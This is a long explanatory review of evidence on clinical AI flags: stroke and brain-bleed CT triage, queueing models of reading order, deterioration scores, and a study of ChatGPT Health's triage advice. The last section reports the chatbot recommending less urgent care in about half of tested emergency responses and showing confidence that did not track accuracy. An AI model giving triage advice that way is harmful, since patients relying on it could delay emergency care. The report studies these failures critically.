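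The effect on disability was unclear. Three months later, 42% of patients in the alert group could live independently, compared with 32% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3 (confidence interval 0.42 to 4.0), so the data are consistent with either a large harm or a large benefit.

A trial of this size could hardly have shown whether the time saved helped patients. An earlier analysis of thrombectomy trials estimated that for every 15 minutes saved, about 4 in 100 patients end up less disabled. At that rate, saving 11 minutes would help about 3 in 100. Even if all of them regained their independence, a trial would need nearly 4,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably.

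Deaths fell much more, from 44 of 140 patients (31%) to 13 of 103 (13%), a drop that eleven minutes cannot plausibly explain. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation, but point out that fewer patients in the alert group had a blocked internal carotid artery or serious bleeding after treatment. Only two patients in the alert group had a blocked basilar artery, which is often fatal, compared with nine in the other group. With so few deaths, several small imbalances in the same direction could account for much of the gap.

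The trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy, which leaves out the people a flag might harm. Patients whose blockage the software missed appear in the results only if staff found it anyway, and false alerts do not appear at all. *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate* (Sheth, 2023) reports a cluster-randomized trial in which such alerts did not significantly change how many patients had the procedure. This suggests the software mostly speeds up treatment that patients would have received anyway.

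### Detection or conversation

The Houston hospitals got a program that reads scans and, at the same time, an app in which everyone involved can see the images and message each other. The alert often reached the team before the images were available on the hospital's own system. But the app also let anaesthetists, nurses and surgeons prepare at the same time instead of one after another, and staff knew that colleagues could see how fast they responded.

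Ebirim, Le and Samaha (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms*, using 101 of the trial's patients. Time to treatment was 2.6 minutes shorter for each additional comment per patient in the app. The number of users per patient made no difference. Teams that write more may simply be better organized, and four hospitals are too few to rule that out. Still, a hospital that buys the detection software but ignores the messaging may not save 11 minutes.

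The trial excluded patients transferred from smaller hospitals, who may have more to gain because no thrombectomy specialist is on site when they are scanned. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* (2026), a review, includes a study of 262 thrombectomy patients in which transfers took 37 minutes less after smaller hospitals adopted the software. In *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for Viz.ai, report faster treatment at one centre, based on 84 patients treated before July 2020 and 138 treated afterwards. Both studies were only before-and-after comparisons.

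### Five scans and one radiologist

A phone alert adds a message, whereas moving a scan to the top of a reading list makes other scans wait longer. Suppose five head scans, A to E, are waiting when a radiologist sits down, and each takes ten minutes to read. Scans B and D show a bleed. The software flags D correctly, misses B and wrongly flags E.

| Scan, in order of arrival | Bleed | Flag | Wait without flags | Wait with flags |
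|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 0 min | 20 min |
| B | Yes | No | 10 min | 30 min |
| C | No | No | 20 min | 40 min |
| D | Yes | Yes | 30 min | 0 min |
| E | No | Yes | 40 min | 10 min |

The average wait is 20 minutes with or without the software. With it, patients D and E each wait 30 minutes less, while A, B and C each wait 20 minutes more. The delay is a nuisance for A and C, but B has a bleed and would have been second in line without the software. B now waits 30 minutes instead of 10, and half of that extra wait is due to the false alarm on E.

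Automation bias could add to the harm if the radiologist takes the missing flag on B as reassurance. The bleeds that software misses are probably often faint ones, which need the most careful look.

### Why the gain depends on how busy the reader is

Real lists refill all day. FDA scientists have modelled this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, begin with one radiologist, scans that arrive at random, and reading times that vary around an average *T*. The load *ρ* is the share of the radiologist's time that the scans take up. Without flags, the average wait is

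*W* = *T* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*).

With *T* at ten minutes, that is ten minutes at a load of 0.5, 40 minutes at 0.8 and 90 minutes at 0.9.

With flags, the radiologist stops reading any unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. Flagged scans wait only for each other, so the same formula gives their wait, with *ρ*₊, the load from flagged scans alone, in place of *ρ*. The average wait over all scans stays at *W*, as it did with the five scans, so unflagged scans wait longer.

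The updated version, *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (2024), uses a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages for 82 cleared products, and assumes that 10% of scans show the condition. With these values, the software flags 19.4% of scans, about half of them wrongly. The formulas give these average waits in minutes.

| Load | Without flags | Flagged scan | Unflagged scan, including a missed bleed | Average gain for patients with a bleed |
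|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 49 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 2 | 111 | 82 |

(The paper's text puts the gain at a load of 0.8 at "about an hour", but its own summary plot also shows 36 minutes.)

Flagging a scan saves little time in a quiet department because few other scans are waiting. In a busy department it saves much more, but it also causes a longer delay for patients whose bleeds it misses. At a load of 0.8, 95 of every 100 patients with a bleed have their scans read 38 minutes sooner, and the other five have theirs read nine minutes later. Most hospitals would accept that trade-off if they knew about the delay for those five patients.

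Two of the model's assumptions overstate the software's benefit. The first is that radiologists interrupt the scan they are reading to open a flagged one. Many finish the current scan first, in which case a flagged scan waits about nine minutes instead of two, and the average gain falls from 36 to 29 minutes. The model also assumes that a flag takes no time to deal with. However, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such algorithms can in some ways slow radiology down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones. If each flagged scan took one minute longer to read, the load would rise from 0.80 to about 0.82, and the average wait for all patients would rise by about five minutes.

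### Emergencies without a flag of their own

The unflagged group also contains people with other urgent conditions. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a list that included patients with blocked arteries and two kinds of bleed: subdural, between the brain and its outer lining, and subarachnoid, in the space around the brain. One flag marked blocked arteries and another marked subdural bleeds, and patients with either condition waited less. Patients with a subarachnoid bleed, which can be just as urgent, waited considerably longer than they did without the software.

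The subdural flag analyses the same scans, so it sometimes went off by mistake for a subarachnoid bleed and moved that patient up the queue. When the researchers made this flag less specific, the delay for subarachnoid bleeds eventually became a time saving.

They also varied the threshold of the artery flag with no other flag in use. At a load of 0.8, patients with a blocked artery gained most when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blockage, roughly twice the rate of the average product. Patients with a subdural bleed then waited up to 15 minutes longer. With more false alarms, their delay grew to about 50 minutes, and the gain for patients with a blocked artery shrank. A manufacturer that tuned its threshold only for its own condition would have no reason to check for delays to other patients.

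A hospital can rank its flags so that a suspected blocked artery goes ahead of a suspected bleed. This helps the first group of patients and somewhat disadvantages the second, but does nothing for patients whose conditions have no flag. These results come from simulations, and nobody has yet confirmed them with records from a department that uses several flags. The FDA scientists have released their software free, so a hospital can enter its own numbers before buying a flagging system. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* lists the software's limits.

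### What happened in real reading rooms

The clearest test of the model concerns a different emergency, blood clots in the lungs. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) studied the use of a flag from the company Aidoc at the University of Chicago. Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat* reports results for more than 11,000 scans from 2018 to 2022. The average time to a report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. Outside those hours, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a change that could be due to chance. The flag's sensitivity was 90.6% and its specificity was 89.9%.

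This was also a before-and-after study, but the off-hours serve as a rough comparison group. If new equipment or the end of the pandemic had sped up all reports, the off-hours figure should have fallen too. A change that affected only the day shift, such as extra staff, could still explain some of the difference.

Results for brain bleeds are less encouraging. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested another Aidoc product on nearly 10,000 head scans from 2021. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that the software made radiologists neither more accurate nor faster with the scans that showed a bleed. The radiologists alone were more accurate than the software alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* AuntMinnieEurope's *Residents outperform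 AI on intracranial hemorrhage detection* describes a Geneva study in which a triage product did worse than on-call trainee doctors on 2,153 scans, and its accuracy varied with the type of bleed.

A flag can be less accurate than the radiologist and still be useful, since it only has to improve the order in which scans are read. But it cannot help much if the order was already good. Doctors who suspect a bleed often mark the scan as urgent themselves, so the radiologist reads it early even without the flag.

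The largest reported gain fits this explanation. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) cites a hospital where the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. Scans that waited more than eight hours were presumably routine ones, from patients nobody suspected of having a bleed.

*AI Head CT Triaging Cuts ER Delays* (Yesil, October 2026) described a study of more than 20,000 emergency visits at several University of Washington sites, apparently presented at a medical imaging conference. Reports took 201 minutes with the software, down from 214. The software's sensitivity was 79.3%, far below the average in the clearance summaries, and its specificity was 94.2%. If 5% of 20,000 patients had a bleed, the software would flag 793 of them, miss 207 and raise about 1,100 false alarms.

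Yesil does not say whether the 13-minute gain applies to all scans or only to those with a bleed. If it applies to all scans, something other than the new reading order must have sped up the work, because reordering leaves the average wait unchanged. If it applies only to scans with a bleed, it is small compared with a wait of three and a half hours.

In the article, patients with a flagged scan reached a hospital bed in a median of 423.5 minutes, compared with 523.0 minutes for those without a flag. Yesil attributes the difference to faster reading of the scans, but the flagged patients probably had a brain bleed and the others probably did not, and hospitals move patients with bleeds to a bed sooner anyway. Measuring the software's effect would require comparing patients with a bleed before and after its introduction.

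### Whether the minutes help patients

Some reported time savings do not lead to faster treatment. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), the software produced a result about 59 minutes before the radiologist did. A hospital could save that much time only if someone acted on the result at once, and nobody is likely to operate or reverse a blood thinner before a doctor has looked at the scan. The software was also less accurate on night shifts.

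The FDA scientists convert waiting time into outcomes by extending the estimate from the thrombectomy trials in a straight line. By this calculation, saving 40 minutes would leave about 11% more stroke patients less disabled. They warn that this depends on their assumed reading times and load. It also depends on scans being read in turn from an ordinary list. In Houston, a team was already waiting for the scans of patients with a suspected stroke, and the software saved 11 minutes.

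There is even less evidence for bleeds. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) includes a study in which patients with a bleed stayed in hospital for an average of 10.9 days before the software was introduced and 9.6 days after. Reading scans somewhat earlier seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, and other changes in care could easily have shortened stays. For lung clots, a Yale team found no improvement in report times or length of stay, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026). The Houston trial also found no clear change in length of stay.

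None of these studies shows convincingly that a CT flag prevents death or disability. A benefit is still likely for blocked arteries, because a randomized trial links the alerts to faster thrombectomy and good evidence links faster thrombectomy to less disability. For bleeds, the evidence is weak both that alerts speed up care and that faster care reduces disability. Future studies would also need to follow the patients whose bleeds the software missed, because these patients can wait longer even when the average wait for all bleeds falls.

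## Deterioration alerts that summon a team and a risk score that only informs

Studies of scores for general risk, rather than for a single condition such as stroke, suggest that it matters a lot who responds to a flag and how. The Epic Deterioration Index estimates whether a ward patient will soon become much sicker, and hospitals have used it to prompt a bedside meeting or alert a specialist team. The Dutch RISKINDEX estimates whether an emergency patient will die within 31 days, and in a randomized trial doctors simply saw the number. Two studies of the Epic index report fewer emergencies or fewer deaths, while almost nothing changed in the Dutch trial. But the Epic studies cover patients already admitted to hospital, not people arriving at an emergency department, so their results do not carry over directly to triage.

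### A meeting at a score of 65

The Epic Deterioration Index combines 31 measures from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, describe it as a logistic regression that predicts any of the following: a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. A rapid response team is a group of clinicians who come to the ward when a patient suddenly gets worse.

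Stanford Hospital tested the index on 6,232 of its own patients and chose a threshold of 65. At that threshold, PPV and sensitivity were both about 20%, so the hospital could expect four false alarms for each correct alert and would miss four in five cases. An alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but the hospital did not require any particular treatment. The project's protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, treats the model, the delivery of its predictions and the staff's response as parts of one system, and the study tested them together.

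Patients above the threshold are sicker than those below it, so a simple comparison of the two groups would make the alert look harmful. Regression discontinuity avoids this by comparing patients close to the threshold. Patients whose scores peak at 64.8 and 65.2 are nearly the same, perhaps differing only by a slightly faster pulse. Without an alert, the risk of an emergency should change smoothly as the score rises. If the risk drops abruptly at 65, the alert is the likely cause.

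Gallo and colleagues fitted a straight line on each side of the threshold, which amounts to

*Y* = *a* + *b* × (*S* − 65) + *D* × [*τ* + *c* × (*S* − 65)].

*S* is the patient's highest score, and *Y* is 1 if the patient had an emergency and 0 if not. *D* is 1 for scores of 65 or more and 0 for lower ones, so *τ* is the size of the jump at the threshold. The researchers gave more weight to patients near 65 and left out anyone more than 7 points away.

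The analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients in four general medical units in 2021 and 2022. Escalations were defined as rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests. At the threshold, the alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). About one patient in ten at the threshold avoided an escalation, but the data are consistent with anything from one in 125 to one in five.

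The method passed several checks. Patients' age and other illnesses did not change abruptly at a score of 65, and scores did not cluster on either side of it. The researchers also repeated the analysis with patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to staff, and found no clear jump (an increase of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1).

The result is still fragile, because the interval included zero once the researchers added patients more than 9 points from the threshold. For deaths alone, the estimate was a reduction of 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise, which does not rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

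Using the highest score of the stay can also distort the estimated benefit. If the meeting works, a patient who would have climbed to 80 may peak at 67 and join the group near the threshold. Gallo and colleagues expect this to hide some of the benefit, because such a patient is sicker than one who would have peaked at 67 anyway. It could also exaggerate the benefit, because patients whose treatment worked stay near the threshold while the others climb out of range. The distortion is probably small, because patients in this range usually reached their highest score at or soon after the first alert.

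Fewer escalations may not mean healthier patients, because a meeting that brings a doctor to the bedside can make a rapid response call unnecessary even if the patient's illness takes the same course. Intensive care transfers, which a meeting cannot replace so easily, fell by an estimated 7.5 points, but that decrease was not statistically significant on its own.

### Eleven hospitals before and after

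RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the same index but alerts the rapid response team directly. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* explains that the group wanted to spare ward staff extra work and avoid delays. A score of 60 or more triggers a text message to the team's phones that gives the main reason for the alert. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software suppresses the message if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

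The choice of 60 instead of Stanford's 65 has no firm basis in research. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, a study of eight hospitals in the US Midwest, notes that the best score to act on remains unclear.

The group's results appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026 and cover 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. In its announcement, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the share of these patients' stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower than before.

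Without adjustment, the odds of death would be 24% lower rather than 18%, so about a quarter of the improvement came from measurable differences between the patients in the two periods. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower the original death rate to about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients, which would be a surprisingly large benefit from a text message.

The additional activations are unlikely to account for the whole drop in deaths. In every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more had an activation and, after adjustment, about three fewer ended in death. If the extra activations alone had prevented those deaths, each would have cut a patient's risk of dying by about 27 percentage points, more than the average patient's entire risk. This is possible only if the extra visits went mainly to the very sickest patients. The teams may also have reached some patients earlier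 than they otherwise would have.

Other changes could have contributed. The hospitals trained staff to use the index, and RWJBarnabas Health attributes the benefit to education, greater awareness and on-screen alerts as well as the messages. The group was also finishing its move to Epic's record system, and staff at some hospitals may still have been learning it. Becker's Hospital Review said the move was due to finish in October 2024, seven months after the alerts went live everywhere. Like the Yale study of TriageGO, this one had no concurrent control group to separate the effect of the alerts from that of other changes.

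The study counted only patients with high scores, so an influx of milder cases could also have lowered the death rate, as with the children's sepsis alert. If nurses who had learned about the index recorded vital signs more often, they would catch more brief abnormal readings, and more patients would reach a score of 60. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would avoid this problem.

Pennic writes that the stable number of intensive care transfers proves that earlier evaluation prevents unnecessary transfers. A before-and-after study cannot prove that, and a shortage of intensive care beds would also keep transfers stable.

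### One changed plan in 644

The MARS-ED trial tested the RISKINDEX in the emergency department of Maastricht University Medical Center. The score uses age, sex and at least four routine blood tests from the first two hours of the visit (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*). It runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a higher risk of death within 31 days.

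Doctors first assessed each patient fully. A researcher then asked the doctor how ill they thought the patient was, how concerned they were, and whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. For patients in the intervention group, the researcher also showed the doctor the score, along with the average risk for people of the same age and sex, and asked if they wanted to change the treatment plan. This happened about two hours into the visit, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah.

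The researchers published the results in *Nature Communications* in December 2025. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the score predicted deaths better than the doctors did, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.73 to 0.76. Yet it changed the plan for only one of the 644 patients whose doctors saw it. Admissions, intensive care use and length of stay were similar in both groups, and 45 patients died in each. A subgroup of doctors gave the score's added value a median rating of 2, which ReachMD calls low.

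The equal number of deaths is weak evidence about the score's effect, because a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to reliably detect an 18% reduction in deaths. The count of changed plans is much more informative. Even allowing for chance, the true rate of changed plans is unlikely to exceed 1%, and the score can only save lives by changing what people do.

Doctors saw little value in the score, perhaps partly because it often told them what they already expected. It matched their expectations in 47% of cases. It was higher than expected in 27% and lower in 25%, together about 330 patients, but even then doctors kept the same plan for nearly all of them.

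A better explanation is that the score arrived after the doctors had examined the patient, ordered the blood tests used to calculate it and formed a plan. Suppose the 71-year-old woman with a cough is on antibiotics and waiting for a ward bed, and the score puts her risk of death at 15% when her doctor expected 8%. Her doctor can't infer a different diagnosis or antibiotic from that number. It might justify closer monitoring, but doctors in the trial had no threshold at which they had to consider that. In other patients, a high risk reflects advanced cancer or frailty, which emergency treatment cannot reverse. A surprisingly low score is no easier to use, because the doctor would have to trust it enough to send home someone who looks ill.

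The choice of patients also left doctors less to decide, since nearly everyone who comes to a Dutch emergency department has already seen a general practitioner, a specialist or an ambulance crew, and doctors admitted 62.5% of the patients in the trial. The questions may also have narrowed the difference between the groups, because considering whether a patient might die within a month can prompt a doctor to reconsider the plan, with or without a score.

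### Alerts with a response that changed little

The three studies differ in too many ways to show on their own whether an attached action makes the difference. Two randomized trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis tested the action more directly. In the earlier one, reported in *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration in Patients Hospitalized* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013), a model paged the charge nurse on four wards and recorded its alerts silently on four others. The charge nurse was to assess the patient and call the doctor, or the rapid response team if the patient was already much worse.

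The model predicted well. Of the patients who triggered an alert, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of the others. Among patients who needed intensive care, the median alert came more than 25 hours before the transfer. But the pages did not reduce intensive care transfers or deaths. On the wards that received them, 16% of patients with an alert went to intensive care and 11% died, compared with 14% and 10% on the wards that didn't. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a nurse's phone call was too weak a response because no specific, effective treatment followed from it.

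The next trial therefore sent the alerts straight to the rapid response team, as the New Jersey hospitals later did. Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, found no reduction in deaths or intensive care transfers, although hospital stays were slightly shorter. Among the 571 patients, 17.8% went to intensive care with the alerts and 18.2% without them. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit like the one reported in New Jersey. According to a commentary on a later study, *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts*, the alerts added nothing to the hospital's existing rapid response system.

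Larger studies without randomization report better results. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that using a model to identify patients for rapid response teams was associated with a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days of an alert. Gallo and colleagues consider that study vulnerable to bias.

### An icon and an ambulance

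The CONCERN trial suggests that a risk score can help patients even when no action is attached to it. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomized 74 units in four US hospitals. The model infers how worried nurses are from what they record and how often, and it shows each patient's risk as a green, yellow or red icon on the list that staff see when they log in. The icon did not interrupt staff, and the rules for calling for help stayed the same. The risk of death was 35.6% lower in units with the icon. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death fewer for every 250 patients.

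The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. A patient who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later counted as a transfer, and unexpected transfers were 24.9% more common with the icon. Part of the drop in deaths with the icon may therefore be deaths that followed a transfer and weren't counted. Twelve of the units without the icon were also intensive care units, compared with nine of those with it. The researchers adjusted for intensive care, but a comparison of all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer, would be more convincing.

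If the benefit is real, one reason may be that the icon gave doctors information they lacked. A nurse who checks a patient every hour can notice a change that a doctor who last visited in the morning does not know about. The Maastricht doctors, by contrast, got a summary of blood tests they had ordered themselves.

A Swedish trial shows that a score can also change decisions about emergency patients, though before they reach hospital. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority callers were waiting. In half of these, chosen at random, the software marked the caller with the highest predicted risk. Dispatchers could still choose someone else. They sent the ambulance to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs when the crew arrived,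 in 68.3% of situations with the mark and 62.5% without it.

That is one better choice in every 17 situations, and the result only just reached statistical significance (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). The researchers stopped after 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, partly because the trial had to be included in a doctoral thesis. The main outcome was the choice of patient, not what happened to that patient later.

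### What explains the difference

The table puts the studies side by side.

| Study | What staff got | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo and colleagues | Alert and a bedside meeting | Just above and below the threshold | No clear change |
| RWJBarnabas Health | Text to the rapid response team | Before and after | 23.1% to 18.6% |
| van Dam and colleagues | Score after the plan was made | Randomized patients | 45 in each group |
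| Bailey and colleagues | Page to the charge nurse | Randomized wards | 11% with, 10% without |
| Kollef and colleagues | Alert to the rapid response team | Randomized trial | No reduction |
| Rossetti and colleagues | Icon on the patient list | Randomized units | 0.55% with, 0.95% without |
| Spangler and colleagues | Mark beside one caller | Randomized situations | Not the main outcome |

Better prediction does not explain the pattern. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores in 362,926 hospital stays. The Epic Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.808, lower than the 0.829 of the National Early Warning Score, which staff can calculate by hand. At a high-risk threshold, the Epic index gave a median of one hour's warning. During the study, rapid response nurses at four of the seven hospitals were getting alerts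 on their phones. If they prevented a patient's decline, the prediction would count as a false alarm, so the figures may understate how well some scores predict.

The St. Louis trials show that attaching an action to a score is not enough either, and the CONCERN trial suggests it may not always be necessary. The evidence fits somewhat better with a narrower explanation, that a score can help when it reaches someone who still has a decision to make and can act on the score. The Swedish dispatcher still had to choose a patient when the score arrived, while the Maastricht doctor had already chosen a treatment. But the St. Louis charge nurses had time to act and someone to call, and their patients did no better, so meeting this condition does not guarantee a benefit.

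The patient group probably matters because it affects how closely staff are watching. A patient on a ward can get worse hours after the last doctor's visit, and a rising score may be the first sign that anyone notices. In Maastricht, a doctor had just examined the emergency patients. A person in a crowded waiting room who saw a nurse for three minutes an hour ago is in some ways more like the patient on the ward. But the RISKINDEX could not have helped at the triage desk, because it needs blood results.

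The Maastricht researchers asked doctors directly about each patient, so study design cannot explain why the doctors changed only one plan. Study design could explain much of the fall in deaths in New Jersey. The evidence that alerting a rapid response team saves lives is therefore weaker than the evidence that showing doctors a risk score after they have made a plan achieves little.

RWJBarnabas Health could test its alerts more rigorously with records it already has, by comparing patients whose scores peaked just below 60 with those whose scores peaked just above it. It could also repeat the second St. Louis trial on a larger scale, withholding a random half of the alerts. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 23.1% to 19.8% would take about 5,000 high-risk patients, less than a quarter of the number in RWJBarnabas's study.

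## ChatGPT Health and the unstated threshold in chatbot triage

Hospitals and manufacturers choose the cut-offs for sepsis, stroke and deterioration alerts. When people at home ask a chatbot whether to go to the emergency department, its answer serves the same purpose as an urgent flag, but nobody has published a threshold for it and no nurse is there to correct it. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information, according to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions. A month later, researchers reported that it had failed to send patients to the emergency department in about half of clear emergencies. Other researchers have since debated whether it lacked medical knowledge, applied too high a threshold, or did badly because of how it was asked to answer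 in the test.

### Sixty cases and 960 responses

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers ran these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) lists lack of insurance or transport as examples of these obstacles.

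For each of the 960 prompts, the tool had to choose one of four letters: A to monitor the problem at home, B to see a doctor in the next few weeks, C to see one within 24 to 48 hours, or D to go to the emergency department now. It also had to give a confidence figure, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had chosen the correct answers using published guidelines. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes, and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half, which were borderline cases.

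Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) recommended C instead of D. The tool also erred in the other direction, advising a doctor's visit in 65% of responses about patients who could have stayed at home. That share was 95% when the vignette gave only symptoms and 34% when it included test results.

The minimizing remarks had less effect than the news coverage suggested. In borderline cases, the recommendation differed from the tool's baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Only 21 of these 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the remarks mainly made the answers less stable, although eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* describes a tendency to suggest less urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the least urgent acceptable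 level. In clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with a minimizing remark (13%) than without one (18%), a difference that could be due to chance, so the remarks do not explain the missed emergencies. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect either, although there were too few errors to rule out an effect.

### Two scenarios behind the 52%

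The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes: two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. After reviewers questioned the small sample, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The table shows how often the tool under-triaged the original and added emergencies.

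| Scenario | With test results | Symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 (0%) |

The 52% is the average of 88% for the asthma attack and 16% for the ketoacidosis case, so it depends on which two emergencies the researchers chose. Averaging all six scenarios gives 17%, but that figure depends just as much on the choice of emergencies. The researchers also tested the last four scenarios more than two weeks after the first two, possibly on a different version of the model.

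If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 52% would run from roughly 40% to 63%. However, sixteen variants of one vignette mostly repeat the same question, so the interval covers only the uncertainty about these two illnesses, not how often the tool would miss emergencies in general. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the tool had not really been tested 960 times if the variations hardly affected its answers. The study does show that the tool repeatedly failed on one asthma case and sometimes failed on one ketoacidosis case.

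The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler had brought only partial relief. In the version with test results, the patient could breathe out at only 320 litres a minute, compared with a personal best of 520, and had slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood. During an asthma attack, people usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring. The tool mentioned this warning sign in an explanation, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

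A physician who audited answers for *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) did not consider the emergency department the only defensible choice in the asthma case. That doubt is more reasonable for the symptoms-only version than for a patient with a known rise in carbon dioxide. The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so the headline figure depends heavily on whether the case is judged a clear emergency.

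A user could not have spotted the errors from the tool's stated confidence. Confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and among answers to the same vignette, those with higher confidence were no more likely to be right.

ChatGPT Health also has a flag in the more usual sense, a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about such thoughts. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a patient with no method in mind. Having considered a method usually indicates greater danger, but the banner appeared for only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had done so. OpenAI has not published the rule that triggers the banner, so users cannot know what its absence means.

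### OpenAI's reply and what people leave out

OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model. According to eWeek, a spokesperson also said the tool is meant for ongoing conversations in which users can ask follow-up questions and add context.

The objection is partly fair because the test prompt stopped the tool from asking for missing facts. But an ordinary conversation can also go worse than a test. Riddle describes a separate study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, in which participants consulted chatbots about medical scenarios they had been given. Only 43% then made the right decision about what to do next. One participant described "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot recommended the emergency room. Another described the same scenario without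 that phrase and was advised to take aspirin and stay home, although the condition was life-threatening.

According to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the chatbots in that study gave accurate advice when they received the scenarios directly. Accuracy dropped when people supplied the information, partly because they left things out or misunderstood the answers. OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the problems. Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that real use would produce at least as many errors as their tidy vignettes. That is plausible, but follow-up questions could also prevent errors, and their study tested neither possibility.

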